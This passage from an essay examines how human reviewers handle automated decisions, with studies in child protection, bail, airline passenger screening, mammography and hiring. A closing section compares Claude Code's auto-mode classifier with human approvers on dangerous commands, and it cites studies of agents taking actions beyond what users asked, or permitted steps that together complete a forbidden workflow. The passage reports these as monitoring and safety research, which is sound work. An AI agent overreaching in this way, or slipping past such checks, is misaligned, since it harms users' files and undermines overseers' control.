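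The staff had information that the faulty score didn't reflect, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's real history in the county's records. They also knew how to read those records from doing the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well, which is the same worry about fading skills as in the example of the plumber's bank.

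The staff may have departed from the wrong scores without detecting the fault. Someone who decides from the call and the records will tend to agree with a correct score, because her judgment and the score both reflect the same family history, and will depart from a wrong one without noticing that it is wrong. This still protects children, but only because she doesn't rely on the score, so the protection would end if she came to trust the score enough to skip the records.

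*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of what a similar score adds in a large Colorado county. The trial followed 4,681 children whom callers reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for only half the households, chosen at random.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which don't depend on what the child-protection agency chose to investigate. An index of visits associated with abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per hundred children, but this result was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). There is reasonable evidence that the score helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

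The teams investigated about as many families as before, but chose different ones. They investigated no more of the high-scoring families, so they didn't get this result by simply following the score. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when they had seen the score, which suggests they had become better at recognising who was safe. Investigators also found injuries on more of the children they visited.

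The score summarised a family's history but included nothing from the new call. A child with no history could therefore get a low score even when the caller clearly described sexual abuse and state law required an investigation, while a child with a long history could get a 20 when the new report didn't amount to abuse. Of the children with the highest scores, 30% had already been investigated in the past year, so another visit might have added little. With the score summarising some of the past, the teams' notes referred more often to who had custody and what had recently changed. Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

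The score also corrected staff decisions. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. The gap was much smaller when teams had the score. Only about 170 children in the sample were Black, so the finding needs to be replicated elsewhere.

For legal and practical reasons, no group in the trial made decisions from the score alone. Grimon and Mills estimated how well such decisions would have turned out and concluded that the teams with the score probably did better, but this comparison depends on modelling and is weaker evidence than the trial itself.

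Staff can also benefit from a score by following it more closely than the Colorado teams did. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, found that supervisors who saw a score gave more services to the highest-risk children and placed more of them in foster care. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

### Airline passengers matched by a rule

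A 2016 EU law requires airlines to hand over booking data on passengers flying into or out of the EU. A police unit in each country compares the data with databases of wanted people and with criteria that officials set in advance, such as a travel pattern associated with drug smuggling. This is a very large rule-based filter. The law requires a person to review each match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it to authorities who can act on it.

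The EU's highest court upheld the law in June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres*, but read it narrowly. Reviewers need clear and objective criteria for checking whether a match is correct and free of discrimination, and they must record the check. They may forward a match only if it gives reasonable grounds to suspect someone of terrorism or serious crime. If the person and the software disagree, the person's conclusion prevails. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, partly because a reviewer may be unable to find out why such a system picked someone, which could make the required human review impossible to carry out properly.

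The court relied on figures showing that individual review found at least five out of six people identified by the automated step in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong matches. European Commission figures for 2019 are similar. The automated step picked out 0.59% of all passengers, and reviewers passed on 0.11% of all passengers to the authorities.

Without the reviewers, thousands of innocent travellers could have been questioned or worse. Many of these errors are probably easy to spot. A passenger may share a name with a wanted person, as the applicant did with someone who went bankrupt, and an officer can check a date of birth or photograph that the booking doesn't include.

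But the figures include no check on the reviewers' verdicts. They don't show how many passengers whose matches were rejected were dangerous, or how many of the 1,100 were innocent. If the verdicts were accurate, an officer who rejected every match without looking would have been right at least five times out of six. So the high rejection rate shows that the filter badly needed review, but it is much weaker evidence of how good the review was. As in any exception-only review, nobody checks the people the filter missed.

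### A second look at mammograms

In Germany's PRAIM study, software checked the radiologist's decision and the radiologist then reviewed any disagreement it flagged, which reverses the usual order. Eisemann and colleagues reported the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened about 460,000 women, including 260,739 in the group with AI support.

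In German screening, two radiologists examine each set of images. If either finds a case suspicious, a conference decides whether to call the woman back. The software adds what its makers call a safety net. If a radiologist marks an examination as normal but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert shows the suspicious area and prompts her to look again. She can change her assessment or keep it. In the terms used for the plumber's bank, the safety net is a learned classifier that escalates some of the radiologist's decisions back to her.

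The AI system produced 3,959 alerts, in about 1.5% of the examinations in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, or 27%. The accepted alerts led to 541 callbacks and 204 breast cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in that group.

The radiologists dismissed 73% of the alerts, which is within the range for drug alerts in hospitals. But these alerts were rare, and each pointed to a spot on an image that the radiologist could check in seconds. Radiologists who dismissed alerts by reflex would have accepted almost none, so the 27% acceptance rate suggests that many did look again.

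Nobody knows how many of the other 2,882 alerts were right. A woman whose radiologist dismissed the alert may not have been called back, so any cancer would have shown up only later, through symptoms or at her next screening. Outcomes are missing here, as they were for the bail judge. The safety net on its own also added fewer than 204 cancer detections, since the other radiologist would have caught some of those cancers.

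The study as a whole found 6.7 cancers per thousand women with AI support and 5.7 without, and the callback rate was slightly lower with AI support. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't adjust for. A randomised Swedish trial, MASAI, has since also found more cancers with AI support. Its results, published in 2025, were 6.4 cancers per thousand with AI support and 5.0 without, among about 106,000 women. MASAI used the software differently, so it supports the wider claim about AI in screening but doesn't test the German alerts.

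### When review adds most

A plausible explanation for these results is that review helps most when the reviewer has information the system lacks, and when the system's errors are common or easy to see.

| Case | What the reviewer had that the system lacked | The system's errors | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Some details in a report | Common but hard to see | About 90% of judges did worse than the score |
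| Bail, Dane County | The case at a hearing | Often too harsh | The judge imposed less needless bail than the tool would have |
| Allegheny hotline | The call and the correct records | Some inputs wrong, which records could reveal | Staff followed wrong scores less |
| Colorado child protection | The new allegation | Blind to the call | Harm fell when teams had the score, and they probably beat it alone |
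| EU passenger data | Other identifying details | At least five in six matches wrong | Reviewers removed most matches |
| PRAIM mammograms | Little, since both used the images | Most alerts rejected, but each easy to check | Radiologists accepted 27% of alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses |

The child-protection cases best fit the idea that reviewers can correct errors when they have information the score lacks. The call was recent and bore directly on the decision, and the score had no access to it. The bail judges also had information that the score lacked, but most of them made worse decisions with it. A missing telephone number, like a caller's description of a bruise, may be known only to the reviewer, but it does little to predict what the person will do. Extra information seems to help only if it is relevant and the reviewer gives it about the right weight.

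The mid-Atlantic city also shows that overrides don't always help, even when a system makes many errors. The study's figures imply that roughly 70% of the people whom judges released against a recommendation to detain stayed out of trouble. The score would therefore have detained many people needlessly, and the judges had plenty of room to improve on it. But they couldn't tell which people these were, because that depended on what each person did after release. A reviewer checking a passenger's date of birth or a spot on a mammogram can see the evidence when making the decision.

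PRAIM fits the explanation least well, because the radiologist and the software looked at the same images. The second look helped because the two missed different cancers, and because the radiologist formed her own view before she saw the alert. A reviewer can therefore help without having information the system lacks, as long as the two make different mistakes.

Six cases can't settle this, especially since they differ in the stakes, in whether people worked alone or in teams, and in how researchers measured success. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise found little evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions. But the plumber's bank can still use the pattern to choose which files to send to an officer. The plumber's file was a good candidate because she could explain the gap in her figures, but a file is a poor candidate when the only question is whether a stranger will still be repaying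 in three years.

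## Experiments on why reviewers defer and what helps

Records of real cases can show that reviewers followed a wrong score, but rarely why. An officer at the plumber's bank might accept a bad recommendation because she started from the score and adjusted too little, or because the model had been right all week. She might also have missed the error, or agreed because the recommendation matched what she already thought of self-employed people. Experiments can help separate these explanations because the researchers decide or know which outputs are wrong. They can also test whether a change to the review helps.

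### Starting from the score

Psychologists use the term anchoring when someone starts from a figure they've been shown and adjusts it too little. Suppose an officer who read the plumber's file without a score would estimate a 4% chance of default. If the officer sees a score of 12% first, that estimate may be 10% instead.

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) measured how risk scores influenced the estimates of 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In June 2018, each participant read 25 short profiles of real American defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Courts had released all these defendants, so the researchers knew what each one did next. Some participants, picked at random, also saw a risk score.

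For each defendant, Green and Chen compared the average estimate from people who hadn't seen the score (c), the average from people who had (t), and the score itself (r):

influence of the score = (t − c)/(r − c)

An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. If people who don't see the score estimate 30%, and people who see a score of 50% estimate 42%, the influence is 0.6. The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

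Seeing the score made people more accurate. Green and Chen graded each estimate as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. People without the score averaged 0.756, people with it averaged 0.786, and the score alone averaged 0.807. Answering 50% every time would get 0.75, so the task was hard for everyone. People who saw the score got only about 60% of the improvement that copying it would have brought, so if accuracy were the only goal, they should have deferred more.

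Participants' main difficulty was telling when to defer. Their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their 25 cases, and the more confident they were in their own predictions, the worse they did. Green and Chen's follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), tested several ways of working with a score. Some improved performance, but people didn't match their reliance to how well the score performed under any of them.

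The score's influence on participants also differed by race. When the score was higher than their own estimates, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Participants also went above the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Part of the reason was that they double-counted past convictions, raising their estimates for people with many convictions even though the score already included them. A loan officer can make the same mistake by marking an applicant down for a missed payment that the model has already used.

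A risk score may even change how people weigh competing goals. A bail decision, for example, balances the risk of a new offence against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked whether seeing a risk score leads people to put more weight on reducing risk. Lee and colleagues cite the work as laboratory evidence that it can, and that this may undermine a policy's goals even when predictions improve.

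### Professionals who didn't follow the number

These participants were ordinary people earning a few dollars. The admissions experiment, in which Lee and colleagues randomly chose which of two models' scores officers saw, is a better test of whether professionals anchor. Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), which could easily be chance. The effect also did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened, as it should have if officers had anchored strongly.

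The experiment could have missed a smaller effect. Its margin of error rules out a rise in the admission rate of more than about one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point rise would mean about a quarter more admissions. The result is more reassuring for the strongest applicants, those to whom at least one model gave a score of 9 or 10 out of 10. The estimated effect for them was slightly negative.

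Lee and colleagues suggest that officers may have paid little attention to the score, or may have used it but ignored modest differences. Both explanations are plausible, since the officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read.

### Trust after a run of correct answers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious the image looks. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the later ones, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

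| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Approximate accuracy over the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by the number of right and wrong suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups did worse than that, and the most experienced radiologists did about as well. Those five had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. They still gave the wrong category in most cases where the suggestion was wrong.

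Trust probably explains part of the deference. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a 2. But every participant saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show that those suggestions caused the trust. It also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it can't rule out that some radiologists would have misread the 12 images without the AI.

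### A system that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that included the missing comparison. In the trial, 48 people classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its advice so that it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

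Half the participants saw the advice before they classified each sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The second group shows how the advice affected people who had already decided.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the system, so they must have overruled correct advice. From the second block on, they did better than the system but worse than the judge-first group had done unaided. The unaided answers didn't get significantly worse over the four blocks, so harder recordings don't explain the fall. Some people gave up a correct answer when the system disagreed.

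In the last block every piece of advice was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants' accuracy was also their catch rate. They rejected 58% of the wrong advice. If a bank's officers did as well against its model, it might be pleased. But here the system was failing completely, and the researchers had added a clue by showing a picture of one heart sound while playing another. (The clue also makes the last block harder to interpret, because the mismatch may have confused people about the sound itself.)

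Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 18 said they had noticed. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people blamed themselves first, because in the judge-first group confidence began to fall earlier than trust in the AI did. This explanation is tentative, since across all participants, confidence after seeing the advice fell by 0.35 on a five-point scale over the trial and trust fell by 0.37, almost the same amount. If it is right, it would help explain why reviewers defer, because a doctor who keeps disagreeing with a supposedly excellent machine may conclude that her own hearing is at fault.

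An auditor with the right answers would have found the fault from the second block alone, because a system that is really 96% accurate gets four or more cases wrong in only about one of every 2,000 blocks of ten. The participants were not told whether they or the system had been right, and many real reviewers also work without that feedback.

### Missing what the system missed

A missing flag can mislead a reviewer, as when an officer reads an unflagged file less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a recent pilot study in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham used eye-tracking cameras to see how this happens. Ten mammogram readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas.

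The tool had missed 14 cancers. The typical reader found 71% of them without the tool but only 39% with it. With the tool, readers' eyes also paused on these images slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time, but such small differences can't fully explain the drop. Readers may have seen the same shadows and judged them harmless because the tool hadn't marked them.

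Wrong marks did much less damage. The tool had marked something in 14 cases without cancer, and readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the tool but only 21% without it. Perhaps they had become more reluctant to call anything suspicious, a shift in threshold in signal detection terms, which would explain both results. A bank should expect the same imbalance, because officers can investigate and dismiss a false flag but have no prompt to investigate an unflagged file.

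Large errors aren't always easier to catch. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

None of these experiments tests how reviewers handle rare errors. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms in the 2023 experiment and for nearly half the cases in the eye-tracking study. Researchers need many errors to get a result from a few dozen cases, but an officer may go through 50 files without seeing an error. If vigilance falls when failures are rare, as the EDPS warns, the experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice.

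### Advice that fits a belief

In the explanations so far, reviewers lean towards the machine's recommendation whatever it is. With selective adherence, they tend to follow advice that matches what they already believe and reject advice that doesn't. An officer who thinks self-employed people are unreliable would accept the plumber's 12% without question but look for a reason to override a 4%.

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether the advice came from software or an expert. This is the best-known evidence for selective adherence, but the third experiment did not find the pattern among civil servants, who make such decisions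 as part of their job. The researchers suspect that officials were on their guard because the experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm had played a part.

Doctors may behave similarly. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a 2026 review, describes physicians who reject correct advice that contradicts their first impression and accept wrong advice that agrees with it.

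In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's research centre ran the largest test with professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked good performers.

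A third of the professionals had no help. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both AI systems equally, but not closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they picked that person only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more if they had fully followed either system. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

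The AI's advice had only a weak influence, but it changed which groups the professionals favoured. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic one turned it into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, so reviewers can pass on a system's bias even when they reject much of its advice.

The experiment is weaker evidence for selective adherence than its conclusion suggests. People's stated preferences affected their choices about equally with either AI and with none, although Gaudeul and colleagues write that people followed the generic AI more when its preferences matched their own. The AI seems to have added its bias to theirs rather than given them an excuse for it. The experiment also paid people more for profitable choices, so anyone who resisted the generic AI on principle would have expected to lose money.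 In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. Later American work supports this conclusion, though its participants behaved differently. In a 2025 University of Washington experiment, people chose three of five candidates to interview, and their choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI advice, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. One possible reason for the difference is that the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so people had little except the advice to go on. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score.

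### When a person and an AI work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They compared people and AI working together with whichever was better alone, which is a stricter test than asking whether AI helps people. On average, the combination did worse. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks did better. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to worsen results when the AI was better.

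The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they don't cover current models, but the pattern has lasted. In the heart-sound trial, the same group of people worsened the results of a good system and did worse themselves when they used a bad one. We can't decide from an average over 106 experiments whether a particular officer should keep a particular job.

### Remedies, tested and proposed

Most of the usual remedies sound sensible, and researchers have tested about half of them.

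| Remedy | What the plumber's bank would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Hide the score until the officer has recorded a decision | Tested, with conflicting results |
| Explanations | Show which facts lowered the score | Tested, with conflicting results |
| Training on failures | Let new officers practise on files the model got wrong | Tested, with some success |
| Planted errors | Slip in files with known mistakes | Used at airports, only proposed for reviewers of AI |
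| Lighter caseloads | Allow twelve minutes a file instead of six | Only proposed |
| Reasons for agreement | Ask for a written reason whichever way she decides | Only proposed |

**Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice** had the best early evidence. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs that made people think before they accepted the advice. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but people disliked the designs that worked best.

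The heart-sound trial tested judging first on people with medical training, and it didn't help. In the last block, participants who had judged first got 52% right, and those who had seen the advice first got 65%. The gap is less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it counts against a large benefit. In an older bail experiment by Green and Chen, 58 participants said that they had formed their own view before considering the score, and 79 said that they had started from the score. Both groups averaged 0.79. This only hints that judging first doesn't help, because participants had chosen their own methods.

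The German radiologists in the PRAIM study also judged first, and some of their second looks did find cancers. Their software interrupted only when it flagged something they hadn't, and it marked the place on the image, whereas the heart-sound system gave only "normal" or "abnormal" every time. Judging first may be useful only if the advice that follows gives the reviewer something to check. Schlicker and colleagues add that judging first may help doctors keep their skills, though nobody has measured that in this setting.

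**Explanations** can make reviewers' decisions worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Wrong recommendations lowered the clinicians' accuracy when the accompanying explanations were easy to follow but left a lot out. Other work from 2021 also found that explanations could increase over-reliance. But a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right.

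These findings can be reconciled if explanations help only when they make the answer easier to check. If the loan officer sees "Declared income £38,000, income found £24,000", she knows what to ask the plumber. "Income contributed 40% of this score" seems informative but gives her nothing to ask about. In the 2026 used-car experiment, a fuller display made people agree with the AI more whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that newer displays haven't solved the problem.

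Some evidence supports **training** that includes failures. The EDPS cites research in which people who had met a system's errors during training showed less automation bias later. Practice on correct outputs alone could increase the bias, and the radiologists in the 2023 study practised on ten correct suggestions. Many staff probably learn new software from a demonstration in which everything works. General experience isn't a substitute for seeing failures in training. Automation bias still affected the very experienced radiologists, and experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial.

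**Planted errors** keep airport screeners alert and give them immediate feedback on what they missed. The feedback may be the most useful part, since participants in the heart-sound trial had none and the European professionals complained of lacking it in their own work. But there seems to be no published trial of whether planted errors help people who review AI outputs catch more real errors. Such a trial would have to count real errors separately from planted ones.

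The case for **lighter caseloads** is indirect. According to the EDPS's summary, a 2017 paper by Cummings found that automation bias can get worse when time is short. In a proposal described in Duke Health's *Comment*, three medical researchers list time to assess an output among the conditions for meaningful oversight. More time plausibly helps, but it isn't enough by itself. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay every recording as often as they liked and take a break halfway, and most still didn't notice that the system was failing.

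Nobody appears to have tested requiring reviewers to give **reasons for agreement** either. The EDPS suggests that reviewers might have to give reasons when they reject an output, which would recreate the imbalance in the Polish job centres, where clerks had to make an effort only when they disagreed. Requiring reasons for agreement too would remove that imbalance. Dratsch told RSNA that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias, which gives the idea some support. However, officers might paste "consistent with file" into every box. A bank could test the requirement cheaply by applying it to a random half of its officers and comparing the two groups' catch rates on planted errors.

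Some proposals take part of the job away from the reviewer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should track a system's results across many patients, because a doctor seeing one patient at a time can't easily notice a gradual decline. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from correcting individual outputs in real time. The calculation about the second block of heart sounds shows why this approach is promising, as long as someone establishes the right answers soon enough. That is easy when a recording has a confirmed diagnosis, but it can take up to three years to learn whether a three-year loan will be repaid.

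### From the laboratory to real cases

The experiments differ from real work in ways that could make participants either less or more careful than real reviewers. Participants in the bail experiment could earn a bonus of at most $2, and nobody went to jail because of their answers. Real stakes might make people more careful. The heart-sound trial took place in a quiet room, without the fatigue, interruptions and pressure from managers that come with real work, so its participants may have been more attentive than doctors on a ward.

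The larger difference is in what reviewers know. Experiments usually give the person and the machine much the same information to make the comparison fair. The physicians had a recording and the patient's age and sex, but could not examine the patient. Field studies suggest that reviewers are most useful when they know something relevant that the system doesn't, an advantage the experiments mostly remove. Lee and colleagues cite two examples. In Allegheny County, the gap between Black and white children in the share of calls sent for investigation was 20% under the algorithm alone, and hotline workers cut it to 9%. In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, about two-thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context that the algorithm lacked.

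Catch rates such as 20% or 58% can't be assumed to hold in a bank or a court, because they depend on how hard the cases were, how often the system was wrong and what it showed people. The direction of the effect is safer to generalise. Professional training didn't protect the radiologists or most of the physicians, and in the heart-sound trial the same people gave worse answers after seeing bad advice than they had given a minute earlier. The admissions officers are the main exception, and they had detailed files, wide discretion and a score that came without a recommendation.

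A loan officer falls somewhere between. She sees a recommendation to decline, as the radiologists saw a category, but she can also phone the plumber. A test on the bank's old files would show how officers respond to the recommendation but not how they follow it up with the applicant, unless the bank gave them a way to ask about the missing £14,000 and get the answer.

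## An automated check and human approvers compared on the same commands

Most of the experiments so far measured how people use a machine's advice. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, instead showed the same dangerous commands to people and to an automated check, and counted how many each stopped. The test concerned its own coding agent, Claude Code, and the company used the results to justify giving a model a job that users had done until then.

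Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that it at first asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to a company post from March 2026, and 97% according to one from August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June about half of the people using the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. These rules were often so broad that the agent could run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all prompts switched off.

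The realistic alternative to an automated check was often no check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, found that user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking.

In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026 and became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, though sessions started by a script still begin in manual mode. Users can switch back, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

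### The order of checks

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The agent lists the branches and prepares a command to delete some of them from the team's shared server. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes the fixed sequence of steps that follows.

The software looks for a matching rule that the user or the company has written. A rule can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt, and in most cases it decides the outcome immediately. If no rule matches, the agent may read files and edit those in its working folder without further review, apart from a few protected files. Everything else, including the command to delete branches, goes to the classifier.

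The classifier sees the programmer's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. Anthropic's March post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes its two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. The second, in which the model reasons at length before deciding, runs only if the first flags the action. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. The longer reasoning cut this to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous actions.

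If the classifier blocks the deletion, the agent gets a notice and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

A model makes most of the judgements in this process. The written rules cover the easy cases, such as reading a file, and the few commands somebody has thought to forbid. The classifier follows a policy that people wrote, which had more than twenty blocking rules in March and has grown since. One rule covers changes to shared infrastructure, but the model has to determine whether a server counts as shared, and whether "clean up old branches" gives permission to delete a colleague's work. The argument that a guardrail carries its authors' judgement therefore applies much better to the user's own ban on a command than to the classifier.

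The classifier can also give different answers about the same action. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave it the same 24 unauthorised actions three times, and it approved 13, then 10, then 16. A fixed rule would have given the same result each time. Anthropic's documentation makes a similar distinction. If a programmer types "don't push", the classifier will block attempts to send code to the server, but it rereads the conversation at every check, and the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long session, so a user who needs a guarantee has to write a rule.

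### One dangerous command each

For the comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, but never ran the command.

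The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' stop rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed. By subtraction, the classifier also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers stopped, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

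| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 together. Adding the person would raise the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people too, so a person reviewing what it lets through adds even less than the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% suggests.

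The order in which people and the classifier act matters far more than those 6 commands. If the classifier only flagged commands and left the decision to users who behaved as these testers did, they would stop only the 137 commands that both had caught, and the catch rate would fall from 89% to 13%. A warning would probably make people more careful, but some evidence suggests it wouldn't make them careful enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who weren't software professionals supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. For one group, a model handled the routine actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the request. People approved 46% of those seven. Claude Code has the same weakness when it returns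 to the user after repeated blocks, because it leaves the final decision to someone who may have approved everything else that day.

### How tired were they?

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, and it is the best measurement so far of the decline that Amazon's Eric Brandwine described from experience. But part of the fall may have occurred because testers who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth sooner, so those who saw the dangerous command late may have been hastier from the start.

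*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to study how reviewer fatigue affects how often an agent should ask for approval. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system asked about every action, compared with 42% when it asked only about the riskiest 64%. These figures depend on the assumed fatigue and don't measure real people, but the simulation shows how more approval prompts could make a system less safe.

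But the testers also approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, before fifty prompts could have tired them. This study gives little reason to expect that a company could catch much more than 17% of dangerous commands just by showing fewer prompts.

Part of the problem may be that prompts don't always show what a command will do. In 31 of the 290 incident reports, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in the script.

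Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better approval prompts help people reject an agent's unsafe requests. Their 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless alone but broke the user's instructions when combined with earlier steps, such as sending an approved auditor a file that turned out to contain raw invoices. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the screen showed the user's original restriction and a sentence on what the steps would do together, they approved 24%, and took a median of 33 seconds instead of 16.

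Showing approvers a plain list of earlier events reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, so most of the gain came from giving them the relevant facts. The further benefit of summarising the consequence was too uncertain to rely on.

### What the comparison leaves out

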